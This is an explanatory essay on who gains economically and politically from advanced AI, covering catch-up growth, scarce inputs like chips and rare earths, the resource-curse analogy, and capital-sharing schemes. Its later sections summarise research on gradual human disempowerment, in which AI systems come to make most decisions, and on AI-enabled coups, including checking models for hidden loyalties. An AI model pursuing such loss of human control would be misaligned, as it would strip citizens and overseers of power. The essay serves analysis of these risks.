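Competition among AI companies determines how they and their customers divide the gain from AI. In a hypothetical example, a German factory makes goods worth €100 million a year, and AI would raise that to €300 million. Supplying the AI costs €10 million in computing. If only one company had good enough AI, it could charge nearly €200 million and the factory would still gain slightly. If two companies had it, each would have a reason to undercut the other until the price came close to €10 million. The factory would then keep about €190 million of the extra €200 million.

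The American government could ban such deals, but American companies would then lose much of their revenue, and Chinese AI companies might take their customers.

Davidson leaves the question open. He asks whether American companies could collect most of the profits even with the machines abroad, then use the money to buy the world's factories. They might also instruct their AI not to help foreign companies copy the new technology. In both cases, control of the AI would matter more than where the robots were. Location would still matter, because the German government could tax or take over a foreign-owned factory, much as South Africa's government could with its mines.

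The choice of Germany also makes the argument look more general than it is. Germany has factories that an American AI company would want to use, but a country with few factories and an unreliable power supply has much less to offer.

### The gap that the Industrial Revolution left

Industrial technology did spread, yet the gap between rich and poor countries still grew, and this is the best reply to the claim that gains spread. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) puts Britain's output per head at about five times Mali's in 1800 and about 25 times Mali's today. The 1800 ratio is rough because nobody has a direct estimate for Mali before 1950, so it relies on figures for West Africa. But the gap has grown too much for errors in that estimate to explain the increase.

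Colonial conquest and the way countries used new technology are both part of the history. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, covers 25 major technologies from the past two centuries in 139 countries. On average, a technology took 42 years to reach a country. Once it had arrived, countries outside the West used it 47% as intensively as Western countries did.

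Poor countries now get new technologies sooner after rich countries do than they used to, but the gap in how intensively the two groups use them has widened. In Comin and Mestieri's model of growth, these changes account for 80% of the divergence in income between rich and poor countries since 1820. So for Benin's income, how much of the economy runs on ChatGPT matters much more than whether people there can open it on the same day as people in Boston.

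Faster growth at the frontier makes catching up harder still. A simple version of a model that goes back to the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps shows why. Suppose a follower closes a fixed fraction λ of its technology gap each year, while the leader's technology improves at a rate g. The follower's technology eventually settles at a fixed fraction of the leader's:

λ / (λ + g)

With λ at 10% and g at 2%, the follower settles at 83% of the leader's level. If g rises to 18% and copying gets no faster, the follower still improves as fast as the leader in the long run, but it settles at only 36% of the leader's level. To get back to 83%, it would have to close the gap nine times as fast as before.

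Japan and South Korea caught up when the frontier was moving slowly. For followers to do as well after AGI, AI would have to speed up copying about as much as it speeds up discovery. Davidson expects AI to help with both, but no one has a good estimate of which it would help more.

### What a ten-year delay would cost poor countries

Coefficient Giving calculates what might happen to poor countries if AI and robots came to do nearly all work. Its model treats the economy as a set of tasks, each done by machines or by people:

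Y = (K / f)^f × (L / (1 − f))^(1 − f)

Y is output, K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, and f is the fraction of tasks that machines do. As f rises towards 1, output depends more on machines and less on workers, so growth speeds up. In the main scenario, rich countries take 15 years to automate every task and end up growing by 18% a year. Poor countries follow the same path ten years later.

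Several things cause the delay. AI is better at office work than at physical work, and poor countries do relatively more physical work. They also pay higher interest on loans to buy machines, and often lack reliable electricity and experienced managers. Low wages also reduce the savings from automation. If a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run, an employer in Seattle saves $15,000 by replacing a worker who costs $65,000, but an employer in Malawi whose worker costs $2,000 would lose $48,000.

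The delay therefore depends on how quickly machines get cheaper. If their cost halves every three years, a country where machines are ten times more expensive relative to labour has to wait a little over three halvings, or about ten years. Coefficient Giving thinks ten years is conservative. The internet reached poor countries only about six years after rich ones, but smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa, and a phone is much cheaper than an automated factory.

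The calculation covers the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, whose average income is $4,200. After 25 years, their average income would be about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. Compound growth explains most of this, since ten years at 18% multiplies income by 5.2. The lost income, discounted at 4% a year, comes to about $1.2 quadrillion, or roughly $220,000 per person. Shortening the delay by one year would be worth about $42.6 trillion.

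These losses are relative to an immediate start. In the model, poor countries still end up much richer than they are today, even though they fall behind rich countries. If every country keeps growing at the same high rate, a fivefold gap remains. If the boost from AI is temporary, the gap closes, because poor countries are still growing fast after rich ones have slowed down. Poor countries could also grow faster than rich ones while growth stays high, but Coefficient Giving thinks this would require growth to come from ideas that poor countries can copy for free. It expects the gains during the transition to come from expensive machines instead.

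The largest assumption is that robots become able to do most physical work. Coefficient Giving accepts that its main point would matter much less if they didn't, because poor countries could then specialise in the physical work that machines couldn't do. The 18% growth rate is also far above most forecasts. AI experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected growth of about 5% a year in 2050 even if AI progressed rapidly. Coefficient Giving replies that those forecasts don't assume full automation.

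AI might also shorten the delay. A Nigerian chemical plant that can't find enough chemical engineers could use an AI system instead. Coefficient Giving sees this as a reason for hope, but doubts that it would outweigh the cost of the machines.

Rasmus Andersen, who wrote the *AGI Growth Atlas*, thinks it is too optimistic to assume a fixed delay. Many countries have still not fully adopted electricity or computing, so a follower may never catch up. He argues that the few countries that did catch up began by using cheap labour to make exports, then invested the earnings in machines. If robots do that work more cheaply, other countries may not be able to repeat what South Korea did. Exports could still help some of them, but Coefficient Giving expects the extra demand to be mostly for tourism, energy and the minerals that go into the machines.

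## The case that owners of scarce inputs gain most

A country can profit from AI without building any if it sells something that AI needs. Once thinking is cheap and plentiful, buyers compete instead for the chips, electricity, minerals and land that they can't easily get more of. The prices of those inputs rise, and the extra income goes to their owners.

The economist David Ricardo made this argument about farmland in 1817. As Britain's population grew, farmers ploughed worse soil, and the price of grain had to rise to cover the cost of growing it there. Grain from good land sold at the same high price, so landlords could charge more rent without doing more work. Economists call this kind of income a scarcity rent, whatever the scarce thing is.

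### Why the split depends on substitution

How much the owners collect depends on how easily producers can replace the scarce input with other inputs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If the price of a resource rises by 1% relative to the price of machines and producers respond by using 2% less of the resource per machine, σ is 2. If they use only 0.5% less, σ is 0.5.

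Take an economy that makes everything from machines, M, and one resource, R. The two have equal weight and start at one unit each, so each group of owners receives half of all income. If σ is constant, output is

Y = [½M^((σ−1)/σ) + ½R^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

In a competitive market, each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output. That makes the price of the resource, relative to the price of a machine, (M/R)^(1/σ). Multiplying this by the relative quantity, R/M, gives the ratio of the resource owners' income to the machine owners' income:

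(M/R)^(1/σ − 1)

Now let machines increase tenfold while the resource stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the ratio is 10 to 1, so the resource owners receive 10/11 of income, or 91%. If σ is 2, the exponent is −0.5 and the ratio is 0.316 to 1, so they receive 0.316/1.316, or 24%. When σ is exactly 1, the formula for output takes a different form, but the shares stay at half each.

| σ | Resource's price relative to a machine's | Resource owners' share | Total output | Resource owners' income | Machine owners' income |
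|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 100 | 91% | × 1.8 | × 3.3 | × 0.33 |
| 1 | × 10 | 50% | × 3.2 | × 3.2 | × 3.2 |
| 2 | × 3.2 | 24% | × 4.3 | × 2.1 | × 6.6 |

The resource owners get richer in every row, even when their share halves. In the first row, the machine owners have ten times as many machines but earn a third of their old income. Output in that row can never double, however many machines people add. So if some fixed input is that hard to replace, the explosive growth in Davidson's argument stops early, and no one can outgrow the rest of the world by building robots.

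Buyers can also replace an input more easily over years than over weeks. A car factory that runs out of magnets has to stop, but given five years its engineers might design a motor that needs fewer of them. The value of holding a scarce input therefore depends heavily on how long buyers would need to replace it.

### Who holds computing power

Chips are currently in short supply. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) judged in May that chip production had come to limit how fast companies could add computing capacity, because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build.

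Most of the chips are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from a research institute, has 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ending up there and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Smuggling makes the Chinese total uncertain. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of China's computing power, but its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. (The H100 dates from 2022, and researchers use it as a unit for comparing chips.)

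Epoch AI calculated that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so if chips earn a scarcity rent, these two mostly pay it.

A stock of chips loses importance quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, companies will sell more computing power in the next year than in all previous years combined. A latecomer could match today's owners fairly soon if it had the money and somebody was willing and allowed to sell to it.

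Chip manufacturing is much harder to copy. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures Nvidia's best chips. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits about half as many transistors into the same area. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

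Much of the gap comes from lithography machines, which print the circuits. Only ASML makes the most advanced kind, and export controls keep those machines out of China. Epoch thinks Chinese replacements probably won't arrive until after 2030. In the meantime SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and costs more.

Memory limits Huawei's output even more for now. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. Nearly all of it comes from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix and the American company Micron. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before American export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In Epoch's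 optimistic case, China devotes 18 times as much manufacturing capacity to this memory by the end of 2030, but Huawei's 2030 output reaches only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

### Who holds minerals and electricity

China dominates mineral refining more than mining. It mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 but produced 91% of the refined output, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). It also produced 99% of the world's low-purity gallium in 2025 but only 36% of the mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

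Many countries have rare earth deposits but lack refineries, people who know how to run them, and customers willing to pay more than the Chinese price. Japan's experience suggests that replacing most of a supply takes longer than a decade. China cut off shipments to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over islands, and Japan then helped finance Lynas, an Australian producer. Over the next ten years, Japan's dependence on China fell from roughly 90% to roughly 60%.

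No country has comparable control over electricity. China generates more than twice as much as the United States, and data centres used only about 1.5% of the world's supply in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026). The shortages are local. Data centres took 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015. In parts of West London, where data centres had taken much of the grid's spare capacity, developers heard in 2022 that some new housing might have to wait until 2037 for a connection.

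A power station can sometimes be built faster than the high-voltage line to carry its output, because the line needs permits and land along its whole route. The valuable asset is therefore a site that already has a grid connection. But σ is still fairly high for an AI company, because if it can't build in West London it can build in Texas or Norway. People waiting for new homes in West London have fewer options.

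### Chips against minerals

The United States began restricting sales of AI chips to China in 2022 and widened the controls in December 2024. China responded by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, during a tariff war, it also began restricting exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that use them. Within weeks, carmakers ran short and paused production at some plants (Jackson, 2025, *US gets rare earth reprieve from China, but not rollback*).

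That October, China announced much broader rules covering any technology in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value. The United States responded by threatening a 100% tariff and a ban on selling China critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). Trump and Xi then met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a one-year truce. China suspended the October rules but kept the April restrictions in place. It also promised to buy American soybeans again, and both governments paused tariffs.

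An input's share of income can be a poor guide to the power it gives its owner. Rare earths bring in little money compared with chips or oil, and the magnets made from them are a tiny part of the cost of a car, but the car doesn't work without them. China used its position to win concessions rather than to charge more, and The Straits Times credits its export controls with helping to make Washington back down.

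American policy on chips changed direction several times. The Hudson Institute records that in April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. It later allowed them again. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200, with the government taking 25%. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the resulting rule could have permitted exports of up to one million chips. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so a million of them could do more arithmetic than all the chips Huawei is likely to make in 2026.

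Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials hoped Chinese companies with access to American chips would put less effort into replacing them, although the timing makes the H200 exports look like a trade for rare earths. Beijing apparently anticipated this strategy. It had already barred its biggest technology companies from buying Nvidia's chips, and it considered letting them have the H200 only if they also bought Chinese chips.

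Nvidia's H200 trade with China lasted less than a year. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The day before, the US Commerce Department had issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely, through data centres in other countries. In April, Epoch AI had described renting chips this way as generally permitted. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

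China threatened countermeasures but did not use its strongest ones. It had already extended the suspension of the October rare-earth rules to 10 January 2027, and on 24 November it extended the suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Beijing has to hold off on new rare-earth controls because they would destroy the truce.

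China hasn't fully restored supplies either. Its rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. The other minerals are still subject to general licensing rules and a ban on sales to the American military, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*. The United States has won a series of short extensions and China got several months of better chips, but each government can still cut off the other's supplies.

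### What the Gulf states paid for chips

The Gulf states have energy, land and plenty of money, but they can't make advanced chips. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States announced a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In return, the UAE agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. It had already promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

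G42, the main Emirati AI company, also had to make political concessions. It had begun to remove Huawei's equipment and had sold its stakes in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The US Commerce Department did not approve advanced Nvidia chips for G42 until November 2025, when it allowed up to 35,000 for G42 and the same number for Humain, a Saudi company.

These terms roughly match what the theory of substitution predicts. An American company could find gas, land and investors elsewhere, but the Gulf states had no other supplier of comparable chips. War has since made the Gulf a riskier place to build. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but probably wouldn't derail the expansion of computing power.

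### Whether restriction speeds up replacement

A country that can't buy something has a stronger reason to make it. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, said he was leading more than 2,000 Chinese companies in an effort to make China over 70% self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Export controls also give Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia. Epoch AI points out that these customers' work exposes faults in Huawei's software, which Huawei's engineers can then fix.

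So far the results are modest. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, but only about 240,000 of them will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half of all the chips will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled.

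The effect of export controls depends on which step of production a government restricts. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* reports that China made much more progress on simpler chips, for which it could still buy the manufacturing tools, than on advanced ones. If the United States had blocked only finished chips, China would have had a reason to replace them and the tools to do it. By also blocking lithography machines and memory, the United States has probably delayed China's replacement of the best chips, though it may face a more determined competitor in the 2030s as a result. This is a judgement, because nobody can observe how fast China would have moved without the controls.

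The United States is the one looking for a replacement in rare earths. In July 2025, three months after China's first rare-earth controls, the Defense Department agreed to buy a $400 million stake in MP Materials, which runs the country's main rare-earth mine. It also guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years, which protects it if Chinese producers cut their prices to drive it out of business. The controls clearly sped up the investment, but MP's new magnet factory is not due to start up until 2028, three years after the first car plants stopped production.

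### From scarce inputs to capital in general

Most investors own shares, bonds and buildings rather than mines or chip factories, and a broader version of the argument says that AI would enrich them too. The same equation shows why, with workers in place of the resource. Adding machines raises workers' share of income when σ between machines and workers is below 1, as with Trammell's hammers, and lowers it when σ is above 1. Full automation would make σ extremely high.

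Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) applies this reasoning to Piketty's argument that inequality would keep rising unless governments intervened. Most economists thought he was wrong about the past, but Trammell and Patel think he could be right about the future, because wealth is distributed much less equally than the ability to work.

In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Rudolf Laine adds that money would become more useful. He observes that rich people currently find it surprisingly hard to buy results. For example, Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, when he founded the rocket company Blue Origin. SpaceX started two years later with much less money and has been far more successful.

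Laine argues that talent is hard to buy. Investors often can't recognise exceptional people in a field they don't know, such people are rare, and many of them care more about their own projects than about a salary. AI would remove most of these obstacles. Once one AI system proved to be an excellent rocket engineer, anyone who could pay for the computing could run a thousand copies of it, and none would leave to start a rival company. A venture capital fund could start hundreds of AI-run companies without looking for founders. Talented people would lose their main way of overtaking the rich, and existing fortunes would be harder to challenge.

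This argument is convincing about results but less so about profits. If Bezos can hire a thousand excellent AI engineers, so can every other billionaire. They may all build good rockets and then have to sell launches at close to cost. Laine himself expects copying to make talent much cheaper. The rich would keep their lead over people with nothing to invest, which is his main concern, but they wouldn't necessarily earn a high return on their money.

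### Competition, falling returns and taxes

Competition affects owners of machines and owners of scarce inputs differently. If anyone can order another robot, the rent on robots falls toward the cost of making and running them, and customers gain. Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2.2% of the value they create fits this pattern. Marciniak sees some of the same pressure in AI, where cheaper models, openly published models and rented computing let new firms enter, though these firms still depend on advanced chips and a few large cloud companies.

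Competition can't increase the supply of a fixed resource. If fifty robot companies need the same grid connection, they bid against one another until most of their profit goes to its owner. Owners of fixed resources therefore gain more as the market for machines becomes more competitive, like the landlords in Ricardo's theory of rent.

Albrecht's point about chips suggests that falling returns are a bigger problem for owners of capital. If a chip earns its owner 30% of its price in a year but loses 25% of its value because better chips have come out, the owner makes 5%. The usual measure of capital's share of income includes the whole 30%, so it can overstate how much richer the owners are getting.

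Scarcity also encourages investors to build too much. Marciniak recalls the internet boom of the late 1990s, when publicly traded American telecommunications companies raised their annual investment from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. By 2002 investment had fallen to $49 billion, and WorldCom, Global Crossing and many smaller companies had failed. Internet traffic kept growing and later companies used the cables, but many of the people who had paid for them lost their money. An oversupply of AI chips would leave less that is still useful, because chips go out of date much faster than cables.

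Buying a resource doesn't guarantee a gain, even if nobody can reproduce it. If investors already expect a copper mine to earn ten times as much after AGI, its price rises now, and whoever buys it at that price earns an ordinary return. Most of the gain goes to people who owned the mine before the price rose. Countries that already have the ore are in the same position, unless they have sold the rights cheaply.

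Governments can take part of these rents too. A tax on land or ore is hard to avoid because the owner can't move either abroad. The American charge on H200 sales also taxes a scarcity rent. If it applied to all $2.4 billion of Nvidia's sales in that quarter, it raised $600 million. Ireland takes its share in kind, by requiring new data centres to provide generation or storage that matches their demand.

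Machines and financial assets are harder to tax, because if one country raises its rate, the next factory may be built in a neighbouring one. The owners of a robot factory that needed no local workers would have even less reason to stay. But the factory would still need power and a site, so countries that controlled those could charge its owners more than other countries could.

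## The case that rulers and owners gain at citizens' expense

A government that taxes a robot factory still has to decide who gets the money. Governments have usually spent much of their revenue on schools, hospitals and pensions, and one explanation is that rulers needed citizens to work and pay taxes, fight wars and carry out orders. If AI and robots did this work, a ruler or a few owners could become enormously rich without anyone else's help, and might see little reason to share.

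History gives this explanation some support. Britain gave nearly all men the vote in 1918, after conscripting millions of them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive because they depended on citizens for labour, taxes and military service. But this dependence can't explain every expansion of the vote. India adopted universal suffrage in 1950, when most of its citizens couldn't read and paid no income tax.

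### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) compares a country with AGI to a country with oil. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. A rentier state, one that lives on income from such resources, needs only a few people to get the oil out of the ground and onto ships. Educating everyone else earns it nothing, and people without money struggle to make demands.

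AGI could put any government in this position. Parents might still prefer human teachers, but the government would have less reason to fund schools because pupils would no longer grow up to pay taxes. Companies would stop hiring, and those that sell to ordinary people would lose their customers as wages disappeared. The owners of land, power stations, chips and robots could still trade with one another and spend the proceeds on whatever they liked, such as a colony on Mars.

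Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than with oil. Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them because oil runs out, whereas AI keeps improving. An oil-rich ruler also still needs human soldiers and officials, but AI could replace them.

Competition between countries could put the more generous ones at a disadvantage. If one country taxes its AI companies to pay everyone an income and another lets them reinvest everything, the first may fall behind, much as Christiano's spenders lose share to his savers. Drago and Laine borrow a historical comparison from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper on how competition shapes states. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite held power. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of infantry, after which power and wealth became less concentrated.

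This pressure is stronger when economies grow faster. Suppose growth is proportional to the share of output that a country reinvests, and one country gives a tenth of its output to its citizens while its rival reinvests everything. If the rival's output doubles every year, the first country's economy will be 40% smaller than the rival's after ten years. If the rival grows 5% a year, the gap will be only about 5%. The first country could also give its citizens little at first and more later, since a comfortable standard of living costs a smaller share of output as output grows.

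### Losing control gradually

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI improved slowly and no one tried to seize power. People influence these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think the systems serve human interests mainly because they can't run without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

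A company that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments can act faster than one that waits for human approval, so cautious companies lose business. Governments face similar pressure from rivals abroad. Companies that have replaced their workers can spend some of the profits on lobbying against limits on AI, and a state that depends on taxes from those companies has less reason to listen to the workers.

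Citizens could also lose the ability to resist the state. Police officers and soldiers come from the population and sometimes refuse orders, but automated forces might never do so. AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it grew. If AI wrote and interpreted the laws, people might find them too complex to use in their own defence.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version, relative disempowerment, in which people get richer while their share of economic power shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. In West London, new homes already compete with data centres for grid connections.

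Drago and Laine expect powerful people to stay in charge, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems could end up making most decisions, even for the rich. A billionaire might have very little control over his own companies if they run on AI that he can't understand.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. This is a large assumption, because in the early stages workers could still vote and strike, and a government that feared losing an election might slow the process. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI's effects on culture could make it harder for people to organise, and they concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

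### Seizing a state with fewer people

Citizens could also lose power suddenly, in a coup. Coups usually need many people to follow orders, and enough refusals can stop one. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government, but the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI would weaken this protection. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group that controlled those systems would need much less human cooperation. The group might be a head of state and a few allies, military commanders, or the leaders of an AI company. They proposed safeguards such as building AI systems that follow the law, checking them for hidden loyalties, and making sure no small group has sole access to the most capable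 ones.

A coup of this kind wouldn't require full automation. Most citizens might still have jobs when a government automated its security forces, but their value as workers would then protect them less. The plotters would need a large advantage in AI over everyone who might resist. If parliament, the courts, regional governments and rival companies had comparable systems, replacing the soldiers wouldn't remove the opposition.

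### What oil states show

Oil states are the closest existing test of what happens when a government stops needing its citizens' taxes. In his 2001 article *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, after allowing for income and other differences. Governments with oil can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for large security forces. Their countries can also grow rich without the schooling and industrial jobs that help people organise. In a later review, *Politics of the resource curse*, Ross concludes that petroleum tends to make authoritarian governments last longer.

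Comparisons between countries can mislead, because Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in much besides oil. A country may also depend on oil because bad government ruined its other industries. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with its own past, using data on natural resource wealth from 1800 to 2006 to test whether countries became less democratic as that wealth grew. This method removes the effect of fixed traits, such as a country's location. They also compared resource-rich countries with others in the same region, in case oil had merely stopped them from democratising when their neighbours did. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to make countries more autocratic.

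Andersen and Ross replied that the relationship had changed during those two centuries. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and began to collect the money themselves. Saudi Arabia, for example, completed its purchase of the oil company Aramco in 1980. Andersen and Ross accepted that oil might not have hindered democracy before the 1970s, but they used Haber and Menaldo's data and models and found that it had done so since about 1980.

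This reply is persuasive because the theory is about rulers who receive the money. It also suggests AI's effect on a government depends on who collects the profits. If private companies keep them, the government still needs taxes, and the companies' owners are the ones who can do without everyone else. Drago and Laine expect AI companies to become rentiers in this sense.

That finding, though, concerns only autocracies that stay autocratic, whereas the intelligence curse would require established democracies such as the United States to stop being democracies because of AI. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not.

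Autocrats with similar oil income have also treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s and later had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think rulers pay for welfare when they fear a revolt, and Oman's sultan spent his first years in power fighting a rebellion in Dhofar province. Drago and Laine answer that a ruler with AI surveillance and armed drones would have much less to fear, and that a ruler who gives in to one threat can return to repression once it passes.

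### Norway and Alaska

When Norway discovered a major oil field in 1969, it had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years and had honest officials, working courts and an active press. The state put much of the oil money into a fund that was worth over $300,000 per citizen when Drago and Laine wrote. They doubt that many countries could copy this, because few begin with such good institutions.

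Alaska became a US state in 1959, nine years before the huge oil discovery at Prudhoe Bay. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to create the Permanent Fund, which saves part of the oil revenue and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's payment to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the legislature could decide the amount each year.

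Alaska is arguably a better test than Norway, because oil supplies only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, so Norway still needs its taxpayers. Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980 and relied mostly on oil revenue for decades, yet it stayed democratic. The federal government helped protect that democracy, since any governor who cancelled elections would have had to confront it.

### Who would control the capital

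Citizens who lose their bargaining power as workers might keep some by owning capital. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks proposals for sharing the gains by how much control they would give citizens over the capital that produces the income.

| Arrangement, from least control to most | Who holds the capital | What citizens could do if payments stopped |
|---|---|---|
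| Philanthropy | Wealthy owners | Appeal to the owners |
| Universal basic income | Private owners, whom the state taxes | Vote for a government that would restore the payments |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | Vote for a government that would use its shares differently |
| Universal basic capital | Each citizen | Vote their own shares or go to court |
| Universal basic capital with switches | Each citizen | Turn off the machines |

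A tax-funded basic income and a state wealth fund could pay out the same amount, but they would differ if companies moved abroad. If the state collects 30% of a company's profits in tax and the company moves its business to another country, the tax payments stop. If the state instead owns 30% of the shares, it is still entitled to 30% of the dividends after the move.

Under universal basic capital, citizens would own shares directly and wouldn't need the state to pass on the income. Direct ownership doesn't always give them more influence, though. A fund that votes 30% of a company's shares as a block can change the company's policy, while millions of small shareholders may never agree on how to vote.

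The most extreme proposal gives each citizen some valuable equipment and a device to redirect, shut down or destroy it. Citizens could then withdraw their machines as workers withdraw their labour in a strike. Trammell and Ho include the proposal mainly to show how far such control could go, and warn that building these devices into critical infrastructure could be immensely risky.

A government could instead give people cash and let them buy shares if they wanted the security. Trammell and Ho list several reasons to provide capital directly. People used to living on wages might save too little. Widespread ownership might protect everyone by keeping the richest from dominating politics, but individuals deciding whether to buy shares wouldn't take that benefit into account. A large fund can also invest in private companies that are closed to small savers.

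A share is only a legal claim, so a government that could cancel a basic income could also confiscate shares, or let a company issue so many new ones to insiders that everyone else's became worthless. Individual ownership would therefore protect citizens better against a parliament that wanted to cut payments than against a ruler who controlled the courts.

### Whether the payments would last

People who distrust a basic income worry that it would depend on a balance of power that no longer existed. Democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution, when employers benefited from literate workers who lived close together in cities. Literacy and city life also made it easier for workers to organise and strike. If the economy no longer needed workers, political support for paying them might fade, even if it took a generation.

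Trammell and Ho think this argument may be too fatalistic. Rich countries already support many old, disabled and destitute people whose labour has little market value. Taxpayers can sustain this support by enforcing it on one another, even if the recipients do no work. Someone who cheats on their taxes faces courts funded by other taxpayers, who keep paying partly because they would face the same courts.

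By the same logic, robot owners could keep giving gifts to everyone else forever, as long as they refused to deal with any owner who stopped. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this arrangement, because a shock or a new bargain among the owners could end it.

Pensions are weaker evidence than they seem that societies will support people whose work isn't needed, because most pensioners used to work, most workers expect to become pensioners, and old people vote in large numbers. Support for people born with severe disabilities is better evidence, because most taxpayers will never claim it, but it costs much less than pensions. After full automation, a few owners might have to support nearly everyone else without ever expecting to need support themselves. The recipients would still be an overwhelming majority of voters, so they would be in a strong position as long as elections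 decided policy.

### Which policies would reduce inequality

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) examines what each policy would do if a government kept it in place, and leaves most of these political questions aside. In its model, output comes from physical capital, which includes chips and robots, and from thinking, which people or AI software can supply. Machines and thinking complement each other because every machine needs instructions.

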